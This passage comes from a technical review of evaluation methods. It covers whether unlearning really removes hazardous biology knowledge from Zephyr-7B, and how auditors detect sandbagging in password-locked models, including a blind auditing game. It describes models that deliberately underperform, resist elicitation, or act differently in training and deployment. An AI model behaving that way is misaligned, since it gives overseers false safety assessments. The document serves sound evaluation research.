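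The comparison can mislead if the control lacks more than the dangerous knowledge. A filter that removes 8% of documents also removes some harmless biology. An unlearned model that keeps this background may learn dangerous material faster than the control even if it has lost every dangerous fact, which would make new learning look like recovery. A better control would keep as much of the related biology as possible. Few organisations can afford to pretrain a control for a frontier model, but O'Brien and colleagues have released their smaller one, so other researchers can test unlearning methods at that scale.

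Training settings can also distort the curves. With unlearning methods designed to slow fine-tuning, a slow rise may reflect a poorly chosen learning rate. Deeb and Roger tested one such method, RepNoise, and after an extensive search over settings they reached the same accuracy as when they fine-tuned the original model. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried 40 settings for each combination of attack and model, and excluded runs that reduced the model's general ability by more than 10%. An evaluator should search settings just as thoroughly for the control, since extra attempts can also raise the best score of a model that lacks the knowledge.

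### Excess description length

In January 2026, Donoway and colleagues proposed measuring, in bits, how much a model gains from fine-tuning. Like the description-length check on probes, their method counts the bits needed to send labels to someone who trains an identical copy of the predictor as the labels arrive. Here the predictor is the language model itself rather than a probe, and it trains on each label before predicting the next.

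Excess description length, or EDL, is the total cost of the labels during this first pass minus what the same number of new labels would cost under the final model:

EDL = Σ ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) − n·L(θ*)

Here ℓ is the cost of label yᵢ for input xᵢ, θᵢ₋₁ is the model after training on the previous labels, n is the number of labels, and L(θ*) is the final model's average cost per label on fresh test data. If the training labels are random, the model can't predict new labels any better after training, so the expected EDL is zero no matter how well it memorises the training set.

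A small example adapted from their toy models shows how eliciting and teaching differ. Each test question asks about one of 100 facts, drawn at random, and has four equally likely answers. At the start, neither the model being elicited nor the model being taught can answer better than chance, so encoding the first label takes 2 bits for both.

The first model holds all 100 facts but splits its probability evenly across four rules for answering: give the correct option, the next one along, the one after that, or the one before. One labelled example reveals the rule and later labels add no bits, so the EDL is 2 bits however many examples follow.

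The second model starts with none of the facts and learns each one the first time it appears. The chance that a given fact has not appeared after n examples is 0.99ⁿ. After 100 examples, about 63.4 different facts have appeared. Encoding the label takes 2 bits the first time each fact appears, for a total of 126.8 bits. The model still has not learned 36.6% of the facts, so encoding 100 new labels would take 73.2 bits. The EDL is 126.8 − 73.2 = 53.6 bits.

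| Examples | Eliciting: EDL | Eliciting: EDL per example | Teaching: EDL | Teaching: EDL per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 2 | 0.02 | 53.6 | 0.54 |
| 200 | 2 | 0.01 | 119.6 | 0.60 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 0.002 | 199.9 | 0.20 |

EDL per example falls from the start when fine-tuning elicits knowledge the model already has. When fine-tuning teaches new facts, EDL per example rises while the model is still encountering them and falls once most examples repeat what it has learned. Total EDL can mislead on its own because, with ten examples, it is lower for teaching than for eliciting, even though the taught model still needs about 1.8 bits to encode each new label and the elicited model needs none. The evaluator has to consider the improvement along with the EDL, preferably at several training set sizes.

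The contrast is sharper with an independent-fact split, where no test fact appears in training. The model that lacks the facts needs 2 bits to encode each training label and would still need 2 bits for each test label, so its EDL is zero. The model that only had to discover the rule still has an EDL of 2 bits and answers everything correctly. This is also why an evaluator might train a suspected sandbagger on just one example.

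The example assumes that the models' probabilities are well calibrated, the labels are correct, the facts are independent, and one exposure is enough to learn a fact permanently. It also assumes that a single rule blocks access to all the facts. If an unlearning method had hidden each fact separately, revealing them would take one example per fact, and the EDL would look the same as for teaching. Deeb and Roger say their attack could miss this case.

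Donoway and colleagues report that Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models showed the predicted patterns on arithmetic and reasoning tasks. Teaching a model a skill in advance, such as multiplication, reduced the information it needed for a related task by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. This is useful evidence because the researchers had put the latent ability there themselves.

EDL depends on the training procedure, so a different learning rate can change it even if the model knew the same things beforehand. Learning the answer format also adds to the total and can hide the pattern, so Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer itself. They give no universal cutoff between eliciting and teaching, and EDL can't show whether better predictions came from knowledge or from a shortcut in the test. An evaluator who uses EDL on an unlearned model would still need to run the same training on a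 model that never learned the material.

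## One unlearned model, several verdicts on dangerous knowledge

Most of the disagreements described so far come from experiments on different models, so it is hard to tell how much the readout alone matters. Zephyr-7B, an open chat model, allows a closer comparison because several teams have tested versions of it that had supposedly unlearned hazardous biology. Depending on the readout, the knowledge appears to be gone, partly recoverable or almost fully intact.

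### What RMU does and what the test measures

The unlearning method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), comes from Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*. RMU doesn't teach the model to refuse. It scrambles the activations that the model computes when it reads hazardous text. The researchers need a forget set, here biology papers on the hazardous topics, and a retain set of harmless text, here Wikipedia articles. Training then minimises

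L = E_forget ‖M(t) − c·u‖² + α · E_retain ‖M(t) − M₀(t)‖²

M(t) is the model's activation vector for token t at a chosen early layer, and M₀(t) is the original model's. The first term pushes activations on the forget set towards a fixed random vector u, scaled by c. The second keeps activations on the retain set close to their original values, and α sets the balance between the two terms. RMU changes only layers 5, 6 and 7 of Zephyr's 32 layers.

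*An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) reports that the effect resembles a switch. A hazardous term in the prompt distorts the activations for all later tokens, and the model then tends to produce gibberish.

WMDP-Bio, the biology test from the previous section, has 1,273 questions. Experts wrote them to cover knowledge that leads up to, borders on or forms part of dangerous knowledge, and removed anything too sensitive to publish. Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge needed to help with misuse, but one with a high score may still be unable to use that knowledge. They checked the test against 122 biology questions they had withheld as too sensitive, and found similar accuracy on the withheld and public questions, both before and after unlearning.

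### Ordinary and rephrased questions

Łucki and colleagues measured Zephyr's accuracy on WMDP-Bio at 64.4% before unlearning with RMU and 29.9% after, compared with 25% for guessing. Accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%. By this readout, RMU removed nearly all the targeted knowledge and little else, although Li and colleagues found large losses in the closest harmless subjects, such as introductory virology.

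The average of about 30% combines two very different groups of questions. *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (Jang, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) reports that the RMU model replied with one of the four letters on only 37% of the questions, and that 39% of those replies were correct, clearly better than chance. On the other questions it produced something else, and the letter with the highest output score was correct 25% of the time, the same as guessing. The questions it answered with a letter may set off the scrambling less strongly, or they may be easier. The original model's accuracy on the same questions would help to separate these explanations.

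Jang and colleagues also tested eight unlearning methods on altered questions. They turned the questions into conversations or poems, translated them, removed technical terms or put filler text in front. The RMU model's accuracy stayed between 26% and 34% throughout. For another method, ELM, one kind of filler raised accuracy from about 30% to 57.3%, compared with 66.5% for the original model. They concluded that ELM suppresses knowledge superficially, while RMU removes it robustly.

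The result for ELM is convincing, but RMU's resistance shows only that these rewordings don't recover the knowledge. Most of them keep the subject of the question, which may be enough to trigger the scrambling. When Łucki and colleagues inspected the activations to choose where to alter the text, the RMU model scored within 2.2 percentage points of the original model on the same altered questions.

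Automated searches for a prompt that elicits the knowledge also gave conflicting results. Li and colleagues ran a standard search on two prompts with a larger unlearned model, Yi-34B, and still got gibberish after 2,500 steps. Łucki and colleagues changed what the search optimised and found the string discussed in the previous section, which brought Zephyr's score to 53.9%.

### Linear probes

To check whether the unlearned model held information that its answers didn't reveal, Li and colleagues trained a linear probe at every layer to predict the correct letter. They trained on half the questions and tested on the other half, and no probe did much better than chance. They took this as evidence that the method had not merely hidden the information. The probes in an early version of their paper tested a variant called CUT, which pushes activations towards those of a prompt describing a novice.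 The conference version of *The WMDP Benchmark* presents RMU, which pushes activations towards a random vector instead. Jang and colleagues probed the public RMU model and also found nothing meaningful.

A shortage of training questions probably doesn't explain the failure, because Jang and colleagues' probes worked on the ELM model when they added the filler text to the prompt. Without the filler, their probes also found little in ELM. Changing the prompt therefore reversed the result, even though the model's weights stayed the same.

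The RMU probes may well measure the activations accurately but reveal little about what the weights store. The correct letter can appear in the activations only if the model has worked out the answer. RMU scrambles the activations by layer 7, so the later layers receive noise and can't retrieve a fact even if their weights still store it. This explanation fits the results of another readout, in which Łucki and colleagues applied the model's output layer to the activations at every layer and compared the scores for the four letters. The best layer's accuracy was 66.2% in the original model but only 31.8% after RMU.

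### A decoder for every layer

Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, replaced the multiple-choice probe with one that generates answers. For each layer they probed, they trained a copy of the unlearned model's output layer to produce the correct answer from the probed layer's activations, one token at a time, while the rest of the model stayed frozen. For WMDP-Bio, they removed the answer options and kept the text of the correct answer. They trained on 80% of the questions (about 1,018) and tested on the rest (about 255). A language model then graded how much of the hazardous answer each response revealed, from 1 to 4.

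A harmless example comes from MUSE-News, a benchmark for unlearning news articles. One question is what year a television presenter hosted a stag party, and the correct answer is 2005. Models unlearned with three methods answered 2004, 2001 and 2000, but decoders at layer 28 produced 2005 for all three.

On WMDP-Bio, the decoders recovered substantial content from every unlearned model. RMU looked best on multiple-choice accuracy, scoring 31.2% compared with 41.6% for SimNPO and 42.5% for NPO, two methods that train the model to make the unwanted answers less likely. But it looked worst when tested with the decoders, which extracted substantially more from the RMU model than from those two. Reisizadeh and colleagues conclude that linear probes can miss knowledge that a generative decoder finds.

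The comparison doesn't show that RMU stores the knowledge nonlinearly, because the decoder is also linear. It multiplies the activations by a matrix to get a score for each token. But that matrix has about 131 million entries (about 32,000 tokens times 4,096 activation values), while a probe for four answer letters has about 16,000. The decoder also had more training questions, a different target and a more lenient grading scale, and its questions omitted the answer options.

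### The theorem behind the decoder

Reisizadeh and colleagues support the experiment with a theorem about how an output layer can hide information. The layer turns the last activation vector R into token scores, V = WR + b, which the softmax function converts into probabilities. Adding the same number to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. If moving R along a direction v raises all the scores equally, the output can't reveal where R lies along v. They call v ε-insensitive when this is true to within ε:

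Wv = λ·1 + u, with every |uᵢ| ≤ ε

Here 1 is a vector of ones and λ is the shift that all the scores share. For example, a model with a three-token vocabulary and an activation vector (r₁, r₂) might give the tokens scores of r₁ + r₂, r₁ and r₁ − r₂. If r₂ = 1, the probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 whatever the value of r₁. The model could set r₁ to 3 for one answer and −3 for another, and a probe would tell them apart perfectly while the output probabilities stayed the same.

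The theorem puts numbers on this contrast. Suppose the position along v is μ_S + ζ, where μ_S depends on the sensitive information S and ζ is normally distributed noise with variance τ². Then

I(S;R) ≥ ½ log(1 + N(μ_S)/τ²)

I(S;Z|C) ≤ ε² Var(μ_S)

Z is the next token, C is the text so far, and N(μ_S) is the entropy power of μ_S, which equals its variance if μ_S is normally distributed. With a variance of 9, noise of variance 1 and ε = 0.01, the activations carry at least 1.15 nats about S and the output carries at most 0.0009 nats.

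The two bounds measure different things, because only the bound on the output assumes that we already know the text so far. In a real model, the text determines the activations, so once we know the text, a sampled token gives no more information about S, however sensitive the output layer is. The proof avoids this problem by assuming that the activations contain noise independent of the text, but a frozen model has no such noise. The geometric point still holds, as the three-token example shows.

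The theorem is also a poor explanation for RMU. RMU doesn't change the output layer, so it can't make that layer less sensitive. It could only move information into directions that the output layer already ignored, and the theorem doesn't show that RMU does this.

### What the decoder may have learned from its own training

A decoder trained on a thousand answers can learn which organisms, techniques and phrases tend to appear in correct ones. It might then write a plausible answer and earn partial credit from the judge, even if the activations contained only the subject of the question.

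The risk is clearer on TOFU, a benchmark about invented authors, where Reisizadeh and colleagues report similar leakage. Its forget set has 400 questions about 20 authors. If the researchers split the questions at random, the decoder was trained on about 16 answers about each author and could have learned the author's nationality or genre from them. Feng and colleagues' results on TOFU suggest that even a split by author might not remove this risk.

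The most useful control would be to train the same decoder, on the same questions, on a model that never learned the material. Reisizadeh and colleagues report no such control, although they used one in their earlier work on repeated sampling, where it accounted for most of the apparent leakage. For WMDP-Bio, the models that O'Brien and colleagues trained on filtered data could be the control. One could unlearn their unfiltered counterpart with RMU and train decoders on both. If the decoders did equally well, their scores would reflect what the decoders had learned in training. An easier check would be to shuffle the answers among the training questions, which would show how well a decoder can score just by learning what answers look like.

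### Five examples of fine-tuning

Łucki and colleagues fine-tuned the RMU model on five abstracts from the forget set, and accuracy rose from 29.9% to 62.4%, just short of the original model's 64.4%. Feng and colleagues describe these five examples as coming from the retain set, but Łucki and colleagues report 61.6% for retain-set text, after ten examples.

Five abstracts from the forget set could teach the model some of the tested facts, but far fewer than the roughly 414 additional correct answers behind a 32.5-point rise. Ten examples from a set chosen to exclude the hazardous material raised the score almost as much. Most of the knowledge must therefore have been in the weights already. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, likewise found that training on loosely related public text can reverse unlearning.

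The knowledge also returned without any change to the weights. Arditi and Chughtai (2024), in *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, removed a single direction from the RMU model's activations, which cleared much of the noise and restored much but not all of the knowledge. They suggested that RMU also has a deeper effect that keeps some knowledge inaccessible even without the noise. Łucki and colleagues measured 54.2% accuracy with this method. When they instead removed a different direction at each layer, calculated from the difference between the original and unlearned models' activations, accuracy reached 64.7%. The apparent deeper effect was probably a limit of removing only one direction. Removing directions only at layers 5 to 7 recovered all the knowledge, which supports the idea that the later layers had kept it and were receiving noise.

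Łucki and colleagues ran the same tests on two other versions of Zephyr, one unlearned with NPO and one trained with DPO to refuse hazardous questions. The table gives accuracy on WMDP-Bio.

| Readout | RMU | NPO | Refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| Own output layer, best layer | 31.8% | 38.6% | 48.2% |
| Fine-tuning on five forget-set examples | 62.4% | 47.4% | 57.3% |
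| Removing a direction at each layer | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |

On ordinary questions, the three versions look almost the same. RMU looks the most thorough when the activations are read through the output layer, but the least thorough under fine-tuning. NPO resisted best overall but lowered MMLU accuracy to 52.1%. Using 1,000 retained examples restored the knowledge in all three versions.

Researchers still compare methods by the first of these readouts, accuracy on WMDP. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) uses it to measure forgetting and reports that its method scores lower than RMU. But the RMU model had low accuracy while retaining nearly all of the knowledge, so an even lower score is weak evidence that a method has removed more.

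### Which results can be compared

| Readout of the RMU model | Labels | Training data for the readout | Metric | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions (Łucki and colleagues) | Correct letter, for grading | None | Accuracy | 29.9% |
| Rephrased questions (Jang and colleagues) | Correct letter, for grading | None | Accuracy | 26% to 34% |
| Linear probes (Li and colleagues, on the CUT variant) | Correct letter | Half the questions | Accuracy on the other half | Slightly above chance |
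| Decoder at each layer (Reisizadeh and colleagues) | Text of the correct answer | 80% of the questions, without options | Judge's grade on the other 20% | Substantial leakage |
| Fine-tuning (Łucki and colleagues) | Correct letter, for grading | Five forget-set abstracts | Accuracy | 62.4% |
| Fine-tuning (Łucki and colleagues) | Correct letter, for grading | Ten retained examples | Accuracy | 61.6% |
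| Removing directions (Łucki and colleagues) | Correct letter, for grading | Activations of the original and unlearned models | Accuracy | 64.7% |

The four rows from Łucki and colleagues are directly comparable because they use the same starting weights, questions and scoring. Jang and colleagues tested the same public model with slightly different prompts, so small differences between their figures and these rows mean little. The linear probe results also have a chance level of 25%, but they come from a variant of the method and only half the test, so they are only roughly comparable with the others.

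The decoder's grades can't be compared with any of the accuracies, so we can't tell whether the decoder recovered more or less knowledge than fine-tuning, after which accuracy was 62.4%. The RMU model in that study may also have had different weights, since its starting accuracy was slightly different, at 31.2%, though a different prompt could explain a gap that small.

### Training against the decoder

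Reisizadeh and colleagues then made the decoder part of the unlearning process. Their method, probe-adversarial representation suppression (PARS), trains decoders at several layers to extract the unwanted text, and trains the model to make even the best decoders fail. The objective is

minimise L_f(θ) + α·L_r(θ) − (β/k)·L_p(θ, φ*)

L_f is an ordinary unlearning loss (here NPO's), L_r is the loss on retained text, and L_p is the total loss of the best decoders φ* at the k chosen layers. Because of the minus sign, the model's training loss falls when the decoders do badly. The tests of PARS covered TOFU and MUSE-News but not WMDP-Bio, so they don't show whether it would work on Zephyr's biology knowledge.

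A decoder should fail on a model trained to make it fail, so relearning is a more informative test. To test relearning, the researchers fine-tuned each unlearned model for 75 steps on a small part of the forget set. For MUSE-News, the verbatim score measures how closely the model's continuation of a news article matches the original, and the knowledge score measures how often its answers contain the right keywords.

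| Method | Verbatim, before | Verbatim, after relearning | Knowledge, before | Knowledge, after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 56.3 | – | 63.7 | – |
| GradDiff | 22.5 | 73.2 | 53.4 | 57.1 |
| NPO | 0.3 | 41.5 | 41.3 | 50.1 |
| SAM | 0.0 | 41.3 | 42.3 | 50.1 |
| PARS | 0.9 | 26.8 | 40.1 | 45.3 |

After relearning, PARS had the lowest score on both measures, below even SAM, a version of NPO designed to resist relearning. Reisizadeh and colleagues put PARS's advantage over SAM at 61% for verbatim text and 19% for knowledge, but the scores in the table give 35% and 10%. Some of the rise in scores during relearning is new learning rather than recovery, since GradDiff, an older method, ended with a verbatim score well above the original model's.

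On TOFU, PARS had no advantage over NPO after relearning. Its leakage score started lower (13.0 against 18.6), but both ended at 20.4. With 64 samples per question, PARS had a leakage score of 73.7, about 13% below the original model's 84.3. The paper's introduction, however, gives the reduction as 82.7% and describes the forgetting as perfect.

Another result suggests that PARS suppresses the text instead of erasing what the model learned from it. Min-K%++ measures how familiar a text looks to a model from the probabilities of its least likely tokens. On TOFU, the original model scored −1.8, the other unlearned models scored between −3.1 and −6.3, and PARS scored −104.6. Reisizadeh and colleagues count a lower score as better forgetting. But a model that had never seen the text would probably not score that low, and such an extreme score could itself reveal what the developer had tried to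 remove.

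## Hidden ability: a blind comparison of tests for sandbagging

A sandbagging model's score on a test of dangerous knowledge depends on what it is aiming for as well as what it can do. When a model does badly, assessors normally conclude that it probably lacks the knowledge, and they grow more confident as more prompts and samples fail, but this assumes the model is trying. If it is sandbagging, a thousand more failures may add almost no evidence. According to the AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*, underperformance during testing could lead to incorrect safety assessments and policy decisions.

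A score far below chance can reveal sandbagging. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) borrows this idea from clinical tests for faked impairments. Someone who guesses on 100 four-option questions should get about 25 right and has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting ten or fewer right, so a person who scores that low is almost certainly recognising correct answers and avoiding them. But when the researchers told small language models to underperform, the models favoured one answer position instead of avoiding correct answers. If the correct answers are spread evenly across positions, this scores about 25%, the same as guessing. An evaluator could check whether a model favours one position, but *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) notes that a sophisticated sandbagger could imitate a weaker model's spread of answers as well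 as its accuracy.

### Models with a known hidden ability

To check a test for sandbagging, researchers need a model whose true ability they know. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained such models in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. The models were trained to perform well when the prompt contains a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it doesn't. The score with the password shows what a model can do, and the drop in score without it shows how much ability is hidden.

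They say a model exhibits an ability if it gives good answers to typical prompts, and possesses it if some reasonable prompt would produce good answers. A prompt that contains a French–English dictionary isn't a reasonable test of whether a model can translate French words, because the prompt supplies the ability. A password has to be uninformative for the same reason.

Greenblatt and colleagues then tried to unlock the models without the password. On tasks that require long answers, such as writing code, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test, this took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer gives the model much less to learn from than a complete solution. Fine-tuning on demonstrations that were often wrong recovered less, no matter how many the researchers used.

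All of this shows how to recover an ability that somebody knows the model has. An assessor who gets a low score from an unfamiliar model has a harder problem, because the model may lack the ability rather than be hiding it.

### The rules of the game

In December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic published *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, which describes a blind test. One team built five models, and a second team of three or four auditors had to work out which were sandbagging and on which tasks. The auditors did not know how the first team had trained the models.

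A sandbagger had to score at least 10 percentage points higher with its password on at least one task. A benign model could score at most 5 points below the model it was made from. The five tasks were reasoning problems (BIG-Bench Hard), programming (BigCodeBench), hacking challenges (Intercode CTF), difficult science questions (GPQA Diamond) and tic-tac-toe against a perfect opponent.

In the first phase, the auditors had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and use probes. In the second, they had another 80 person-hours with the same models and could also fine-tune them on up to 16 demonstrations from a stronger model. They did not learn their results between the phases. They could compare each model with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model they knew to be benign, but were not allowed to use comparisons among the five, because a real auditor may have only one untrusted model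 to examine.

To win, the auditors had to assign a sandbagging probability of at least 90% to every sandbagger and at most 50% to every benign model. A referee also had to rate the evidence for each accusation at least 4 out of 7 for legibility. In a practice game with simpler models, they had caught one of two sandbaggers and raised no false alarms.

| Model | Truth | Probability of sandbagging, first phase | Second phase |
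|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbags on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbags on hacking only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign | 95% | 95% |

The auditors classified one model correctly in the first phase (Oak) and two in the second (Cedar and Maple). After the first phase, they were confident that Cedar was the only model that should be deployed. Even their correct classification of Oak was shaky, because they gave a 92% probability that it was sandbagging on reasoning, where its password made no difference, but only 75% on hacking, where it did sandbag.

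These totals are weak evidence of the auditors' skill. Someone who flipped a coin for each model would have a 50% chance of getting two or fewer right, and someone who called every model benign would get three right. The probabilities are also unreliable measures of the auditors' confidence, because the winning thresholds gave them a reason to exaggerate. How each readout behaved is more useful evidence.

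### Transcripts and prompts

The auditors read transcripts themselves and used language models to search them for deliberate mistakes. They had tested one of these automated searches on synthetic transcripts of models told to sandbag, and it caught 84% of cases. It was little help with Cedar, and the auditors found nothing suspicious in Cedar's transcripts.

The auditors found a lot of behavior that looked suspicious in the benign models. Yew was functionally identical to the trusted reference model, but the auditors expected it to be more capable, so its habit of repeating failed commands seemed suspicious. An automated investigator treated Baobab's 49.9% accuracy on the science questions as a possible sign of calibrated underperformance because it was so close to 50%. In the practice game, the search tool had flagged an unmodified benign model more often than any other model.

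Prompting worked no better. The auditors tried 16 system prompts, including psalms and instructions to do badly. They reasoned that an irrelevant or harmful prompt should raise a model's score only if the model had been holding back. But benign models often improved too, and different models responded to different prompts, so the reference model was a poor guide to what was normal. Cedar gained less from prompting than Yew did. Oak's 8-point gain on the hacking task correctly raised suspicion, but after the game the researchers found that average gains did not differ significantly between tasks where a model was sandbagging and tasks where it wasn't.

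A large gain can mislead, as Maple's results show. Maple normally succeeded in 5% of its tic-tac-toe games, but in 48% after the auditors put a successful game in the prompt, which they took as strong evidence of sandbagging. However, the opponent always made the same replies, so a model could succeed by copying the moves in the example. The example also showed Maple how to call the game's tools correctly.

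### A useful probe that nobody trusted

The auditors adapted their probes from the Goldowsky-Dill design. Cedar's probe scores were high across many tasks compared with both ordinary conversation and the reference model. No other model showed such a consistent pattern. After the game, the researchers confirmed that Cedar's scores were lower when it had its password, even among equally correct answers.

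During the game, however, the auditors gave this evidence little weight, partly because the same method had produced false alarms. Harmless habits of phrasing in Baobab and Oak set off the probes, and the auditors noticed this but had no clean way to correct for it. Maple's scores also looked high compared with the small set of harmless conversations the auditors had chosen as a baseline, but the difference disappeared with a larger and more varied baseline.

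One of their checks did work. They told each model to underperform and looked at whether its probe scores rose as its accuracy fell. Oak's probe scores did not rise, so they disregarded its probe. The later analysis supported this decision, because Oak's scores were no higher when it was sandbagging than when it had its password.

A trustworthy baseline is hard to find in any such audit because the auditor has to compare probe scores with those on text where the model is behaving honestly, and doesn't know which text that is. If the model also underperforms on the baseline text, its probe scores elsewhere will look normal. The auditor could avoid this by choosing very different text, but then a difference in scores may reflect only the change of subject.

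### One correct demonstration

In the second phase, the auditors fine-tuned models on a single transcript in which Claude Opus solved a problem from the test. They trained for up to 64 passes and kept the version that scored highest on that test. The table gives gains in percentage points. The last column includes the reference model and the three benign models.

| Task | Cedar, with password | Cedar, after one demonstration | Largest benign gain after one demonstration |
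|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 15 | 17 | 10 |
| Programming | 4 | 9 | 8 |
| Hacking | 27 | 28 | 7 |
| Science | 8 | 17 | 10 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 37 | 41 | 70 |

After training, Cedar did at least as well on every task as it did with its password. Oak's hacking score rose from 28% to 64%. One demonstration therefore restored full performance in both sandbaggers, but only Cedar's result came from the blind phase. The auditors ran out of time to train on tasks that use tools, and the researchers measured Oak's recovery after the game.

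Oak's gain also overstates how much ability was hidden behind the password, since the password raised its score by only 13 points. Llama-3.3-70B, the model Oak was made from, reached 63% after the same kind of training. Besides removing the sandbagging, the demonstration may have repaired accidental damage from Oak's earlier fine-tuning and brought out ability that the original model did not show by default.

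Training on a task other than the suspected one exposed hidden ability in Cedar but not in Oak. Training Cedar on a science demonstration raised its hacking score by 17 points. Training Oak on reasoning and programming, where it was already trying, did not improve its hacking score, and the auditors wrongly lowered their estimate of the probability that it was sandbagging. Greenblatt and colleagues had found that demonstrations of one locked ability could unlock others, even with different passwords, but assessors can't rely on this if a model sandbags on only one task. Training the models to stop refusing harmful requests did not raise any sandbagger's score, although earlier studies had found that it could.

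### Removing underperformance without proving it

A gain after training combines the hidden ability that the training restored, h, with the ordinary benefit of training, b:

G = h + b

An assessor observes only the total gain, G, so uncertainty about the ordinary benefit, b, makes the hidden ability, h, uncertain too. On the science questions, the three benign models and the two original Llama models gained between 5 and 10 points from one demonstration. If Cedar's ordinary benefit was in the same range, its 17-point gain implies that it had been hiding between 7 and 12 points, which fits the 8 points that its password restored. Baobab's 10-point gain implies that it had been hiding between 0 and 5 points, and it was in fact hiding none. The auditors could use only the reference model for comparison, which gained 6 points, so 4 points of Baobab's gain still seemed unexplained. On tic-tac-toe,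 the ordinary benefit ranged from 0 to 70 points, so Cedar's 41-point gain was not evidence of sandbagging.

As with the deception probes, false alarms matter more when the behaviour is rare. Suppose 5 of 100 models are sandbaggers, and all 5 gain at least 10 points, but so does one in five of the 95 benign models. Then 19 of the 24 models that gain that much are benign.

The same training could still work perfectly for measuring risk. If it brings all 100 models up to their full ability, the assessor can tell from the new scores which ones are dangerous, even without knowing which were sandbagging before. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* therefore recommends that developers train on examples of the test task where practical.

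Detection still matters because a model that underperforms on purpose is a different problem from one that needed a better prompt. A developer who finds deliberate sandbagging would have reason to distrust the model's other results too. *Propensities Please* (2026) tests whether a model would sandbag if it had a motive. For example, the researchers tell the model that a high score on a dangerous-ability test will lead to modifications that stop it from helping users. This doesn't require knowing the model's true ability on every test, but a positive result shows only a tendency to sandbag and doesn't establish that any earlier score was too low.

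### Why success after the game counts for less

Once the auditors knew the answers, the researchers tried several more methods. Some looked promising, but that is weaker evidence than success during the game.

One reason is luck. There are ten ways to pick two models out of five, so a method that assigns random scores has a one-in-ten chance of ranking both sandbaggers above all three benign models. The study evaluated ten methods. If all ten were useless and independent, the chance that at least one would produce a perfect ranking is

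1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

Choosing the layer, baseline or threshold after seeing the answers adds to the problem, as it did with the probes for evaluation awareness. A blind auditor has to make these choices beforehand and decide which methods to use in the limited time.

Adding random noise to a model's weights can improve its performance, and *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2024) called such an improvement a reliable sign of sandbagging. In the later analysis of Cedar and Oak, researchers divided each model's best accuracy at any noise level by its accuracy without noise. The ratio averaged 1.09 on tasks where the models were sandbagging and 1.04 where they performed well. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.018), but the ratios varied too much to classify individual cases reliably. Choosing the best of several noise levels also tends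 to raise the ratio even when a model isn't sandbagging.

Unblinded researchers could also compare each sandbagger's gains from prompting with those of the original model it was made from, and this comparison made prompting informative. An auditor of a new frontier model would be unlikely to have an equally capable version known to be benign to compare it with.

Blinding alone doesn't make a test hard. *AuditBench* (2026) describes an earlier game in which three of four blinded teams found a model's hidden objective. That game did not include benign models designed to test for false alarms, and such models caused most of the auditors' errors in the present comparison.

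### Beyond trained-in sandbagging

The auditing game can't provide reliable error rates because it had only one team of auditors and ten models, counting the practice game, and all four sandbagging models were based on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The tasks had clear correct answers, so the results may not carry over to open-ended research, where subtle underperformance is harder to recognise and good demonstrations are harder to write.

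The builders also trained the models directly to underperform. Like the earlier maths sandbagger, these models may have had little or no belief that they were holding back, which could make probes less effective. They also didn't need to reason about whether to sandbag. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) instead used prompts that gave models a reason to underperform, and the models' written reasoning nearly always revealed it. Replacing that reasoning with reasoning from a control run restored the correct answers. Reading transcripts might therefore work better on models that still have to think through the decision in writing.

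Some follow-ups in 2026 looked inside locked models. Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026), in *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, compared the average activations of models when they were answering honestly and when they were underperforming. They then took an underperforming model and, at a single layer, moved its activations along the direction of that difference to the honest average. They measured recovery as

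R = (accuracy after the edit − accuracy when locked) / (accuracy when honest − accuracy when locked)

The edit restored the ability in 28 of 33 runs, with a median recovery of 96%. Because the edit did not change the weights, its success is better evidence that the ability was already there than success with fine-tuning would be. The edit failed at every layer on models locked with circuit breaking, but reusing stored attention data from a prompt with the password worked on those models. Both methods depend on researchers knowing how to make the model answer honestly, so neither has passed the kind of blind test that the auditors faced.

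Training can also fail as a readout. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) built models that resisted attempts to bring out their abilities through reinforcement learning but still performed well on related tasks.

*Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision*, another 2026 follow-up, studies the case where the supervisor is weaker than the model and can't supply perfect demonstrations. Fine-tuning on the weaker supervisor's examples broke the sandbagging, and reinforcement learning then brought out the remaining ability. Reinforcement learning alone almost always taught the models to exploit the grader's mistakes instead. The combination worked only when the models could not tell training from deployment, because models that could tell were able to perform well during training and sandbag again afterwards.

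## Testing whether the model uses what a probe decodes

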